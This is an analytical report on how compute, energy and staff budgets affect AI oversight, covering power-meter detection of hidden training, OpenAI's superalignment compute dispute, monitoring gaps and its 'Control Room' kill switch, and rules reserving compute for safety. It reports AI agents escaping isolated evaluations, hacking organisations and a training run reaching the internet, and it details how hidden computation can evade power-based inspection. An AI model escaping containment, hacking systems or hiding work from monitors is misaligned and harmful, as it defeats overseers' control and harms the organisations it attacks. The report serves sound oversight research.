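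When electricity is short, an operator can more easily delay non-urgent experiments and reviews of what agents have already done. If the shortage lasts a few hours, postponing reviews may do little harm, provided the agents' actions are reversible and the monitors catch up overnight. Under a permanent limit, the backlog would never clear. If there isn't enough electricity to run a monitor that approves actions before they happen, the operator would have to stop the agents or let them act unchecked.

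An operator that followed only these incentives would probably cut optional experiments and after-the-fact reviews first, then large training runs, and customer traffic last. Developers don't always follow them. OpenAI, for example, paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

The evidence on grid limits concerns delayed data centres and includes no documented case of a developer cutting oversight for lack of electricity. The claim that power limits could weaken oversight is inferred from the costs.

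### What the EU requires developers to document

Outsiders could use energy figures to check what a developer says about its computing. Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" and the computing resources they used to train it. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* notes that this requirement applies to providers, not to businesses that deploy the models.

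If a provider does not know the energy consumption, it may estimate the figure from the computing resources used. This makes the duty easier to meet but much less useful as a check. At the H100's 1.3 kilowatts and 400 trillion operations a second, 20 GWh corresponds to roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the provider calculated the 20 GWh from its own count of operations, the two figures would agree even if the count were wrong, and finding the error would require a separate meter reading.

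The figure also provides little information about monitoring, because the annex covers the model's energy consumption but not that of the systems that monitor it. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) argues that successive drafts of the Act weakened its environmental provisions, particularly on the energy used for inference. The European Commission has since consulted on how to measure energy use in training and inference, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

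### How much computing a power meter can confirm

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests detecting unauthorised training by comparing a data centre's energy use with the level its operator reports. This works only for sites inspectors know about, and electricity use alone is a poor way to find the others. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a steady 10 MW load does not identify an AI site, since at least several hundred data centres worldwide draw that much. Inspectors would also need help from utilities, and a site that generates its own power would not appear in grid records.

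Even at a known site, total energy is a weak measure of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, divide a chip's energy use into three parts:

energy = declared operations × energy for each + hidden operations × energy for each + overhead

An electricity meter measures only the total energy used, and the energy for each operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. In measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, it varied by a factor of two for the same kind of declared work. If an inspector has to accept the higher figure as honest, they can't rule out that the declared work used less energy and the operator used the difference for something else.

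In a demonstration, the researchers kept the chip's total energy use from looking suspicious while hiding computation equal to 41% of what the chip could have done in the whole period. They calculated a worst case of 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a number format that runs faster than the declared one.

The worst case fell to 5.9% when the inspector could rerun the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, and made several assumptions about the hidden work and the idle power. But inspectors have no deployable way to observe a chip's clock speed, and without the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the worst case near 100%. These figures come from one chip model, and the study has no equivalent figures for a whole data centre.

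### Which kind of computing a power meter can detect

Power readings can show whether chips are doing training or inference, because training produces two patterns that inference does not. Across many chips, power rises during calculation and falls during communication, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. On a single chip, the update to the model's numerical values at the end of a training step also leaves a distinctive pattern.

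Four studies tested this with different equipment. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used sensors built into the chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) each used a probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter for a whole facility.

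| Study | Main result | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari (on-chip sensors) | 98% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp (probe on one chip) | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson (probe on one chip) | At least 99.9% of training periods detected | At least 99.9% detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated facility meter) | At least 96% of training periods detected | 87% of runs detected within a day |

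The on-chip sensors take readings once a second without measurably slowing the work. Rahman and Tajdari contrast this with a detailed profiling tool that adds 1,200–5,300% to running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. The sensors' weakness is that the operator's own software reports their readings. An external probe avoids this problem, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to require physical access and probably a continuous presence on site.

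Kimpson recorded only permitted work and had the system flag anything that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One false alarm is too few to estimate a precise rate, but if 10,000 chips each had a probe with that rate, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. They would need to sample the chips, combine readings or screen the alarms automatically before a person saw them.

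This method also depends on recording the permitted work completely and honestly. With one incomplete recording, the system missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work, so an inspector would have seen nothing wrong. The inspector could expose that fault by running known training, because the system flagged only 0.17% of it. But this test can miss a recording that contains a little training.

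A facility meter would need far less equipment. In the simulation, Kimpson and colleagues needed only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. They set the false-alarm rate at 1% of five-minute periods, or about three false alarms a day. By combining periods, they cut this to about one per 1,000 days of monitoring at each site. The strongest disguise they tested still escaped detection 13% of the time after a day, but in small-scale training it took 93% more compute to reach the same result. They have not yet tested the method on a real facility.

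A regular cycle does not prove that a site is training a model. Kimpson and colleagues note that large batches of inference, including bulk evaluations, may produce a similar pattern. A developer could therefore trigger an alarm by running many safety tests, and inspectors would need the developer's records to explain the signal.

These methods could help enforce a limit on training, but they can't yet confirm that a developer uses the promised amount of compute for monitoring. Agents and language-model monitors both run inference, and none of the four studies tested whether the two can be told apart. A monitor processes much more text than it generates, and the two tasks draw power differently, so a probe might detect some of the difference. But customers who submit long documents would produce a similar pattern.

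### Energy targets and monitoring

A badly designed efficiency target could discourage monitoring. Suppose a regulator rated models by the electricity they use per task. If an agent used 100 watt-hours on a task and its monitors used another 20, the developer could improve its rating by almost 17% by switching the monitors off. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses, does not create this incentive. Monitors count as part of the IT load, so removing them would reduce the site's total energy use without improving its PUE.

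The AI Act's documentation duty does not limit how much energy a model uses. According to the Sustainable Digital Infrastructure Alliance (SDIA), the Act also calls for technical standards on energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. The Commission's study may lead to an energy label. The standards or the label could count energy used for monitoring as waste, depending on which energy use they cover.

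Monitoring can use little energy. A filter with a 1% overhead, like the one Anthropic described in January 2026, would need 1 MW for 100 MW of inference, or about 9 GWh a year. Probes can use less. Monitoring is less likely to be this efficient for agents whose work needs a reviewer model or an investigation.

If the energy used per task falls tenfold a year, about a month of efficiency gains would offset even a 20% overhead from monitoring. A label could also list monitoring energy separately, so that developers wouldn't look wasteful for checking their models. This would give outsiders a rough measure of how much each developer spends on automated oversight.

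## Whether tight budgets have crowded out verification

The risk that a power shortage would weaken oversight is an inference from costs. The evidence on compute and staff time is more direct, because people at OpenAI and Anthropic have described how their companies divide both. Some of that evidence suggests crowding out, meaning that a developer reduces or skips checks because the necessary resources went to other uses.

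### A test for crowding out

A missing check counts as crowding out only if three conditions hold:

- The people in charge knew the check was useful.
- They cut it or left it undone.
- They did so because they wanted the compute, money or staff time for something else.

The first condition excludes sensible savings, such as using a probe instead of a reviewer model on routine traffic. The third excludes technical faults, legal limits and honest mistakes about risk, which can leave activity unchecked whatever the budget.

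The software company that doubled its output meets only part of the test for crowding out. Its staff reviewed a smaller share of the code as the amount of code grew faster than the number of people, but nobody knows how many of the skipped reviews would have found a fault.

The hardest thing to establish is why a check didn't happen. Spending figures can show that training grew faster than monitoring, but not why. A record of a refused request for compute would be better evidence, especially if it included the reason given at the time. Companies rarely publish such records, so the absence of proven cases is weak evidence that tight budgets rarely crowd out verification.

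### The 2023 superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that share, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI had just disbanded the team of about 25 after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left.

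OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request "flex" compute for projects that came up between budget meetings. Kahn's sources said executives routinely refused the team's flex requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said a shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

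If these accounts are right, OpenAI left work undone that it had publicly called essential. The refusals are unusually direct evidence of how executives set priorities. But most of the work was research into controlling future systems, so the loss may have delayed better checks without removing any existing ones. The sources didn't say which projects received the chips instead. Leike's remark suggests they went to products, and he was in a position to know, but he didn't name one.

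Internal politics may have contributed to the team's poor access to compute. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after that, when the team no longer had a leader with enough influence to argue for its share. One source disagreed and said the problems had existed from the start. The political explanation doesn't rule out scarcity, since a team needs less influence when there is enough compute for everyone.

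OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They described doing more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future models safe. OpenAI moved the team's researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a possible case for that change, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. If executives had refused the requests because they considered testing more useful, the first condition would not be met, but Altman and Brockman did not explain the refusals in their reply, as Kahn reports it.

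It is also unclear whether OpenAI had broken the pledge by May 2024. One source said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. At 5% a year, OpenAI would have owed the team about 4% after ten months. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, it would have owed less than 2%. OpenAI could have given the team very little compute and still been on schedule, so the refused requests are stronger evidence than the failure to reach 20%.

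The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Outsiders therefore can't check their accounts against OpenAI's allocation records or judge how much each source had seen.

### Why later figures are not comparable

OpenAI still rations compute internally. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers have to ask top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models often got nothing, or too little to validate their research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected that account and said long-term research still received most of the company's compute. The dispute was about long-term research, and the article doesn't report any refused safety request, but it shows how much a project's compute can depend on executives'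 priorities.

In September 2026, Chen said that 5–10% of compute had moved from training to safety. This figure and the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023 measure different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the share of its pledge that OpenAI now meets.

| | 2023 pledge | Chen's 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of figure | A promised total | A change from an earlier level |
| Percentage of what | Compute secured by July 2023 | Presumably OpenAI's current compute |
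| Purpose | Controlling superintelligent systems | Safety work in general |
| Period | Four years | Not specified |

The most important difference is that OpenAI's computing power grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Twenty per cent of the first figure is 40 megawatts, while 5–10% of the second is 95–190 megawatts, so the smaller percentage could represent two to five times as much capacity. This comparison is rough because the compute OpenAI had "secured" in 2023 may have included chips it had ordered but not yet received, and its capacity has probably grown since the end of 2025.

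Safety work's total share of compute is also hard to infer from a change in that share. Another five percentage points would double a 5% share but increase a 20% share by only a quarter. "Safety" can include alignment research and security tests as well as monitoring, so the amount of checking may have risen by much less than 5–10% of compute.

Chen's figure confirms that training and safety work compete for the same chips at OpenAI, but it doesn't establish that safety work had needed the extra compute earlier and been refused it.

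### Why OpenAI's monitors missed some workloads

Before July 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored the workloads it considered riskiest. The cybersecurity evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach was not among them, so it went without a check that OpenAI already used elsewhere. When OpenAI described its expanded monitoring in August, it did not name cost as the reason for the gap, which has at least three other possible explanations.

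OpenAI probably had the compute and money to monitor its cyber evaluations before July. Monitoring takes substantial compute, but OpenAI announced the expansion only four weeks after discovering what its agents had done, so it could evidently find the chips. At a 20% overhead, monitoring an evaluation that used $1 million of inference would have cost about $200,000, far less than a two-week halt to RL training on its newest models. OpenAI may still have given monitoring a low priority because the chips were more useful to its researchers and the danger seemed small.

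Misjudged risk is the explanation that best fits OpenAI's own account. The company ranked internal deployments and RL runs highest because they could combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. An evaluation in an isolated environment would rank lower if the isolation held. OpenAI also acknowledged in July that its evaluations of a long-running model had missed some kinds of failure.

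However, WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that some outside researchers have found further incidents with rogue agents that, they say, OpenAI knew about but kept quiet. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked a popular software service in May. If the monitoring staff knew about that attack before July, an honest mistake about risk is a less convincing explanation. Neither article establishes when they learned of it.

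The third possibility is a lack of engineering time. Engineers have to connect the monitors to each workload's transcripts and tool records, and after the incident OpenAI had to examine its research workloads one by one. METR and Redwood Research also found possible gaps in its Codex monitoring, which suggests that intending to monitor something was not enough. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This could mean that engineers were already working on the expansion before the incident, though the statement also makes the company look less reactive.

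A shortage of engineers would still count as crowding out verification if OpenAI had knowingly given other work to the people who could connect the monitors. OpenAI didn't report in its August post what work it had given them.

Privacy is the weakest explanation. Promises about customers' data can restrict what OpenAI monitors in external use, but internal evaluations involve no customer conversations to protect.

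The explanations also overlap. A company ranks its workloads by risk because it doesn't plan to monitor them all equally, and limited compute and engineering time are obvious reasons for that. Limited resources may therefore explain why OpenAI left some workloads unmonitored, while misjudged risk explains why the cyber evaluation was one of them. An internal proposal to monitor such evaluations, rejected for lack of resources, would settle the question. Without one, limited resources remain a plausible but undocumented cause.

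### Where Astra's compute went

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed example of how a company reallocates compute when a safety rule restricts its use. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had critical cyber capabilities. It then restricted work on Astra to higher-security research environments.

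In the following week, the GPUs allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, OpenAI reported in September. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages are enough to work out how large Astra's share had been. If A is Astra's allocation before the restriction and B is the allocation to other models:

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

B is therefore about 2.9 times A, and Astra had about a quarter of the total. For every 100 GPUs in the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed, the change looked like this:

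| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

The restriction greatly reduced RL on one class of models but cut the total by only about 2%. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers switching to models the restriction did not cover, and that researchers reported finding other uses for the compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this happened inside a company that wanted the restriction to work. A company that merely complied with such a rule would have even less reason to leave its chips idle.

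OpenAI did not drop a check to free the GPUs, so this is not a case of crowding out. It suggests that compute freed by a safety rule will mostly go to more training unless someone reserves it for another purpose. At a 20% overhead, 15 GPUs could monitor 75 GPUs of inference. OpenAI may have expanded its monitoring with other chips, and some of the additional RL on other models may have been safety work. The published figures cover only RL workloads and don't separate safety work from other RL.

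The restriction may have interrupted some safety tests. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute for Astra-class RL went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. If that was also true in the last week before the restriction, those tests were using at least 12.7 of every 100 GPUs. Afterwards, Astra had only 10.4 for all purposes, so its safety tests would have lost at least two of every 100. OpenAI says it prioritized moving safety and alignment workloads to the new environments, which would have shortened any interruption, and some tests may have continued on other models. A security rule, not a competing project, caused any interruption.

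The switch could also have reduced monitoring coverage. OpenAI's August rules required RL with tools to be monitored only if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This requirement would no longer have covered any compute that moved to less capable models, although OpenAI did not say which models gained compute.

### Anthropic's delay and staff transfers

Anthropic has since diverted staff and time from its next model to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the changes on 30 November 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference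 teams. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

At $600,000 a year each, the cost assumed earlier for METR's staff, employing 100 people costs $60 million a year, or about 0.5% of what Anthropic was spending on compute for training, research and internal use. The larger loss is whatever they would have contributed to the next model. Amodei also considers six weeks a substantial delay, because often only a few months separate the leading American companies. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a competitor, a six-week delay would halve its lead.

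Anthropic can still use most of the chips for experiments or customers during the six-week delay before the training run starts, much as OpenAI's researchers found other work for the GPUs they could no longer use on Astra.

The 14-day wait should be an even smaller burden, because researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the new one's advantage for two weeks. Testers would have time for four consecutive 72-hour attempts, or for several rounds of shorter tests with repairs between them. They could still miss a capability that appears only after months of internal use.

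Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard. The decision is therefore a clear example of a developer choosing to spend more on oversight, but it is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic spent too little before. The company evidently had useful safety work for more than 100 additional people. That work may have been understaffed for some time, or the need for it may have grown as the models became more capable.

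The same uncertainty applies to the more than 18,000 security issues Anthropic has found and fixed in its own systems. Many must have existed before anyone looked for them. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry, which suggests that new tools made the work practical. If so, Anthropic did not knowingly leave all of them unfixed to save money.

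### Businesses that deploy agents

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that businesses decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets rather than on risk. They compare this to a hospital that chooses which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. If they are right, tight budgets could be crowding out verification at many companies that buy AI, whatever the developers do.

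One example is a bank whose AI agents verify new clients' identities and check their credit histories. The bank would have to store a record of each model call, reasoning step and tool use. Automated monitors would add to its inference bill, and experts would have to decide whether flagged decisions were defensible or discriminatory. Other companies would hold some of the records, so the bank might not be able to get them even with a larger budget.

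The potential harm from agents is growing as well. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking actions, such as editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. In March, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

These costs make the claim plausible, but Srikumar and Nguyen give no data on how businesses choose what to monitor. To see what such data would need to include, suppose a bank can spend $200 a day on monitors. Each day, its agents summarise 9,000 meetings, which cost 2 cents each to monitor, and assess 1,000 loan applications, which cost 20 cents each.

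| What the bank monitors first | Meetings monitored | Loans monitored | Share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest sessions | 9,000 | 100 | 91% |
| The riskiest sessions | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |

In a survey that measured only how much activity businesses monitor, the first approach would score far higher, even though it leaves 90% of the loan decisions unchecked. A useful survey would record the cost of monitoring each kind of agent and the harm it could do, then test which better predicts coverage. The PYMNTS survey of AI budgets doesn't show which does.

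Research on coding agents offers a partial test of Srikumar and Nguyen's claim. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study adjusted their checks to the stakes. Both they and the company that He and colleagues studied ran short of staff time, not money for tools. This supports the claim only if "engineering budgets" includes staff time, and well-resourced software teams may not be typical of banks or hospitals.

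Some companies probably fail the first condition too. A company that has never built a monitoring system may not know what it would detect. If so, the company has neglected a check without knowingly trading it for something else.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that businesses concentrate monitoring on their riskiest agents, as network security teams learned to do. This would be better than choosing the cheapest checks, but OpenAI also ranked its workloads by risk and still left out the evaluation that went wrong. A business that follows the advice should keep checking a random sample of the agents it considers safe. The sample has to be fairly large to catch individual cases. Network security teams sometimes log one packet in 1,000, and at that rate the bank would miss a single bad loan decision 99.9% of the time.

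Some critics would rather restrict what agents can do than monitor them. For an agent that only summarises meetings, removing its access to payments may well take fewer resources than monitoring it. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures someone has predicted, and the escape from OpenAI's isolated environment supports their argument.

### Competition and the stock market

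Competition makes each chip and each engineer more valuable for product work, so companies give up more when they use them for checks. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 outperformed OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks, The Irish Times reports. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, the company later wound down its Sora video app and Atlas browser and moved resources to its coding agent. Altman admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind on pre-training.

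In these examples, OpenAI took resources from less important products and research, as a company protecting its safety work would also do. The examples show that competition can make a company move resources quickly, but not that checks lost any. The shortened testing of 2025 is better evidence that they did, because it affected checks directly, though OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to automation.

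Customers can add to the pressure. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' promises to slow down worried some startups that buy from them. A startup that has built its product on one developer's models may look for another supplier if it expects those models to stop improving. eWeek also expects monitoring overhead to reduce developers' profit margins, which shareholders would notice.

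Yet the stock market has not prevented costly decisions. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its share sale until 2027, citing safety concerns. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Because Anthropic had already raised that money, it could risk disappointing investors more easily than a company about to sell shares.

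Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the time it announced the delay. The fall came before the announcement and during a wider sell-off of AI shares, so it does not show how investors judged the decision.

### Incidents and liability

Incidents can raise oversight spending even when competition is fierce. After the July breach, OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring and paused some AI development, which Fortune reports it had never done before over safety concerns. In September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* quotes an OpenAI executive committing to higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development".

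One company's incident may also lead others to check their own records. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its breach, Anthropic announced that a review of 141,000 evaluation runs had found that Claude had hacked three organisations. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. At Anthropic, at least, the evidence was in runs that had already taken place, so an earlier review could have found it with little work beyond reading the logs.

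Spending after an incident comes too late to help its victims. Such spending may also concentrate on the last failure. After an escape from a cyber evaluation, a developer has good reason to monitor those evaluations, but less immediate reason to monitor a workload that has not yet caused trouble. Srikumar and Nguyen also argue that monitoring built after a breach always costs more than monitoring built in advance.

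Liability could encourage developers to pay for monitoring before an accident happens. Suppose a monitor costs $1 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. It prevents $5 million of expected damage a year, so society gains from it. A developer liable for only 10% of the damage would reduce its expected payments by $500,000, half of what the monitor costs, so it has a financial reason not to use one. The developer would break even if it were liable for 20%, and at 50% its expected payments would fall by $2.5 million.

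It is unclear how much of the damage developers would have to pay for, and how much a monitor would change the chance of an accident. Political pressure may affect developers sooner than court judgments do. By August 2026, after incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A company that expects such laws may spend more on oversight early, either to be ready for them or to persuade lawmakers that the laws are unnecessary.

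OpenAI's slowdown in August had another cause besides the breach. Fortune notes that OpenAI had already committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development if a model reached the Critical threshold, to give itself time to work out further safeguards. It made that commitment before it knew which model would be affected or how much the pause would disrupt its research.

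## Rules that protect or require spending on oversight

OpenAI's promise to pause at the Critical threshold made a decision about oversight in advance. Other rules also make such decisions in advance, by reserving money or compute for oversight, stopping models from running without it, or placing legal duties on the developers whose systems could do the most harm. These rules are hardest to keep when developers could make more money by using the same chips or staff elsewhere, because they then have a reason to look for ways around the rules.

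### A fixed share of the budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that safety research was lagging, since only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and that training bigger models would not solve the open problems.

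Devoting a third of its R&D compute to safety would be a large change for Anthropic. A third of its spending on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 is about $2 billion, while its 6% safety share implies roughly $350 million. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that halving the compute for capability research slows it to about 71% of its earlier pace. On that assumption, cutting capability work from 94% of R&D compute to two thirds would slow it by about 16%.

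A developer could also reach the target by relabelling work. OpenAI lists improvements to reward models, which score a model's behaviour during RL, among its alignment techniques. A better reward model discourages cheating, but it probably also makes the product more reliable. Anthropic's 6% figure excludes work that advances safety and capability equally. If that work took 15% of R&D compute, counting it would raise the share to 21% without any change in the research. The rule also has to define the total that the percentage applies to and the schedule for meeting it, which OpenAI's 20% pledge in 2023 failed to do.

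Even an honest count of oversight spending doesn't measure how well the oversight works. If a rule had required misuse filters to use at least 10% of inference compute, Anthropic would have had much less reason to cut the filters' overhead to about 1%. Requiring developers to spend a share of their whole research budget on safety avoids this problem, because a developer can move the savings to other safety work. But a developer could meet that requirement with safety research alone and leave most of its agents unmonitored.

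The main advantage of reserving a fixed share of compute for safety research is that the amount grows with the company. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% provides twice as much after half a year. Gan also finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability. Such work is also the hardest to classify. The AI Futures Project, which Gan cites, proposes a minimum compute share for transparent safety research. Transparency would let outsiders challenge how work is classified, though some findings about monitors' weaknesses may be unsafe to publish.

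### Who gives up the compute

A minimum share of compute for safety leaves open which other use has to shrink. Gan compares taking the compute from customers with taking it from capability research, in a scenario that begins when AI can automate coding and ends 18 months later with systems that outperform top experts. At the start, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

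Taking compute for oversight from customers does not delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new capability, but the developer also operates each dangerous model for longer. Customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available when the research ends. How much the wait for chips matters depends on whether they can be used to serve customers. Anthropic has warned investors that it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

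Gan finds that taking compute for oversight from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research if customers would receive more than 63.5% of all compute once development ends. Below that level, capability research should contribute too. The result also changes if capability research already uses more than about 64% of compute. Gan places one frontier developer above this second threshold because at least 73% of its compute spending goes to something other than paying customers.

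But that figure includes free use. In Anthropic's accounts, training, research and internal use took at least 66% of compute spending. Subtracting an estimated 4% for safety leaves 62%. This is a minimum, so the true share could be above or below the dividing line.

In the model, taking 11.5% of customers' services during the 18 months, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting chance. Gan assumed the starting probabilities and does not present the results as forecasts. They are more useful for comparing sources of compute than for deciding how large the safety share should be.

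### Oversight as a condition of running

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required one for every research workload in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that can refuse a workload access to its models:

1. A researcher registers a job, and Control Room gives it an identification number.
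2. The job sends this number with every request for model output.
3. The software that runs the model checks whether Control Room still authorises the job.
4. If a person or a monitor has ordered the job to stop, every model it uses refuses its requests.

The last step takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier authorisations to handle the volume of requests. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the rest of the job's code may keep running but gets no more output from the models. Raj explains that OpenAI does not rely on that code to stop itself because research code is decentralised and changes often. All research inference, however, passes through far fewer software routes.

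Control Room changes the incentives for teams within OpenAI. Previously, a job could run just as well without a monitor, so a team in a hurry could save compute and engineering time by leaving it out. Now, if OpenAI makes monitoring a condition of approval, a team that leaves out the monitor gets no model output. Teams would then have to include monitoring in the compute and engineering time they budget for a job.

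Control Room is also fail-closed, so if it breaks down, the models refuse all requests until it recovers. An outage that idled 100 MW of research capacity would waste about $97,000 an hour, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 million per megawatt a year. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to keep the service working. Letting the models run during an outage would save that money, but the company would be unable to stop them centrally until the service recovered.

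In the September breach, a model in training reached the internet. Monitors flagged it quickly, but NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the training run failed to stop automatically as expected, and that staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, more than 250 times Control Room's maximum delay.

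Control Room would not have decided whether to stop that run. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* points out that the 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives an order. If a monitor misses a problem, it sends no order and the job continues. Control Room also covers only research. OpenAI says it can already withdraw models from outside customers quickly, but has not said how long that takes.

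The approval process could also become a formality. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". How strict Control Room is therefore depends on how much evidence OpenAI accepts as sufficient.

Staff time may limit that evidence. If researchers started 500 workloads a week and a proper review of each took four hours, OpenAI would need 50 full-time reviewers. With only 20, it would have to delay most of the workloads, approve many together or spend about an hour and a half on each. Researchers waiting for compute would probably press for the faster reviews.

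Bengio and colleagues propose a stricter version for the most powerful systems. Developers would have to support falsifiable claims about risk and would be liable if those claims proved false. Governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, and independent experts would check the evidence. OpenAI, by contrast, sets its own standard and could relax it under pressure.

A central gate like Control Room is much harder to skip than a monitor that each team has to install. Diario TI reports that OpenAI continuously searches for models running without it. An outside inspector could check for such models more easily than judge hundreds of separate monitoring systems. However, CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results.

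### Training-compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and imposes additional duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

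If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective each year. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $26 million after five years, so the law would cover developers with much smaller budgets.

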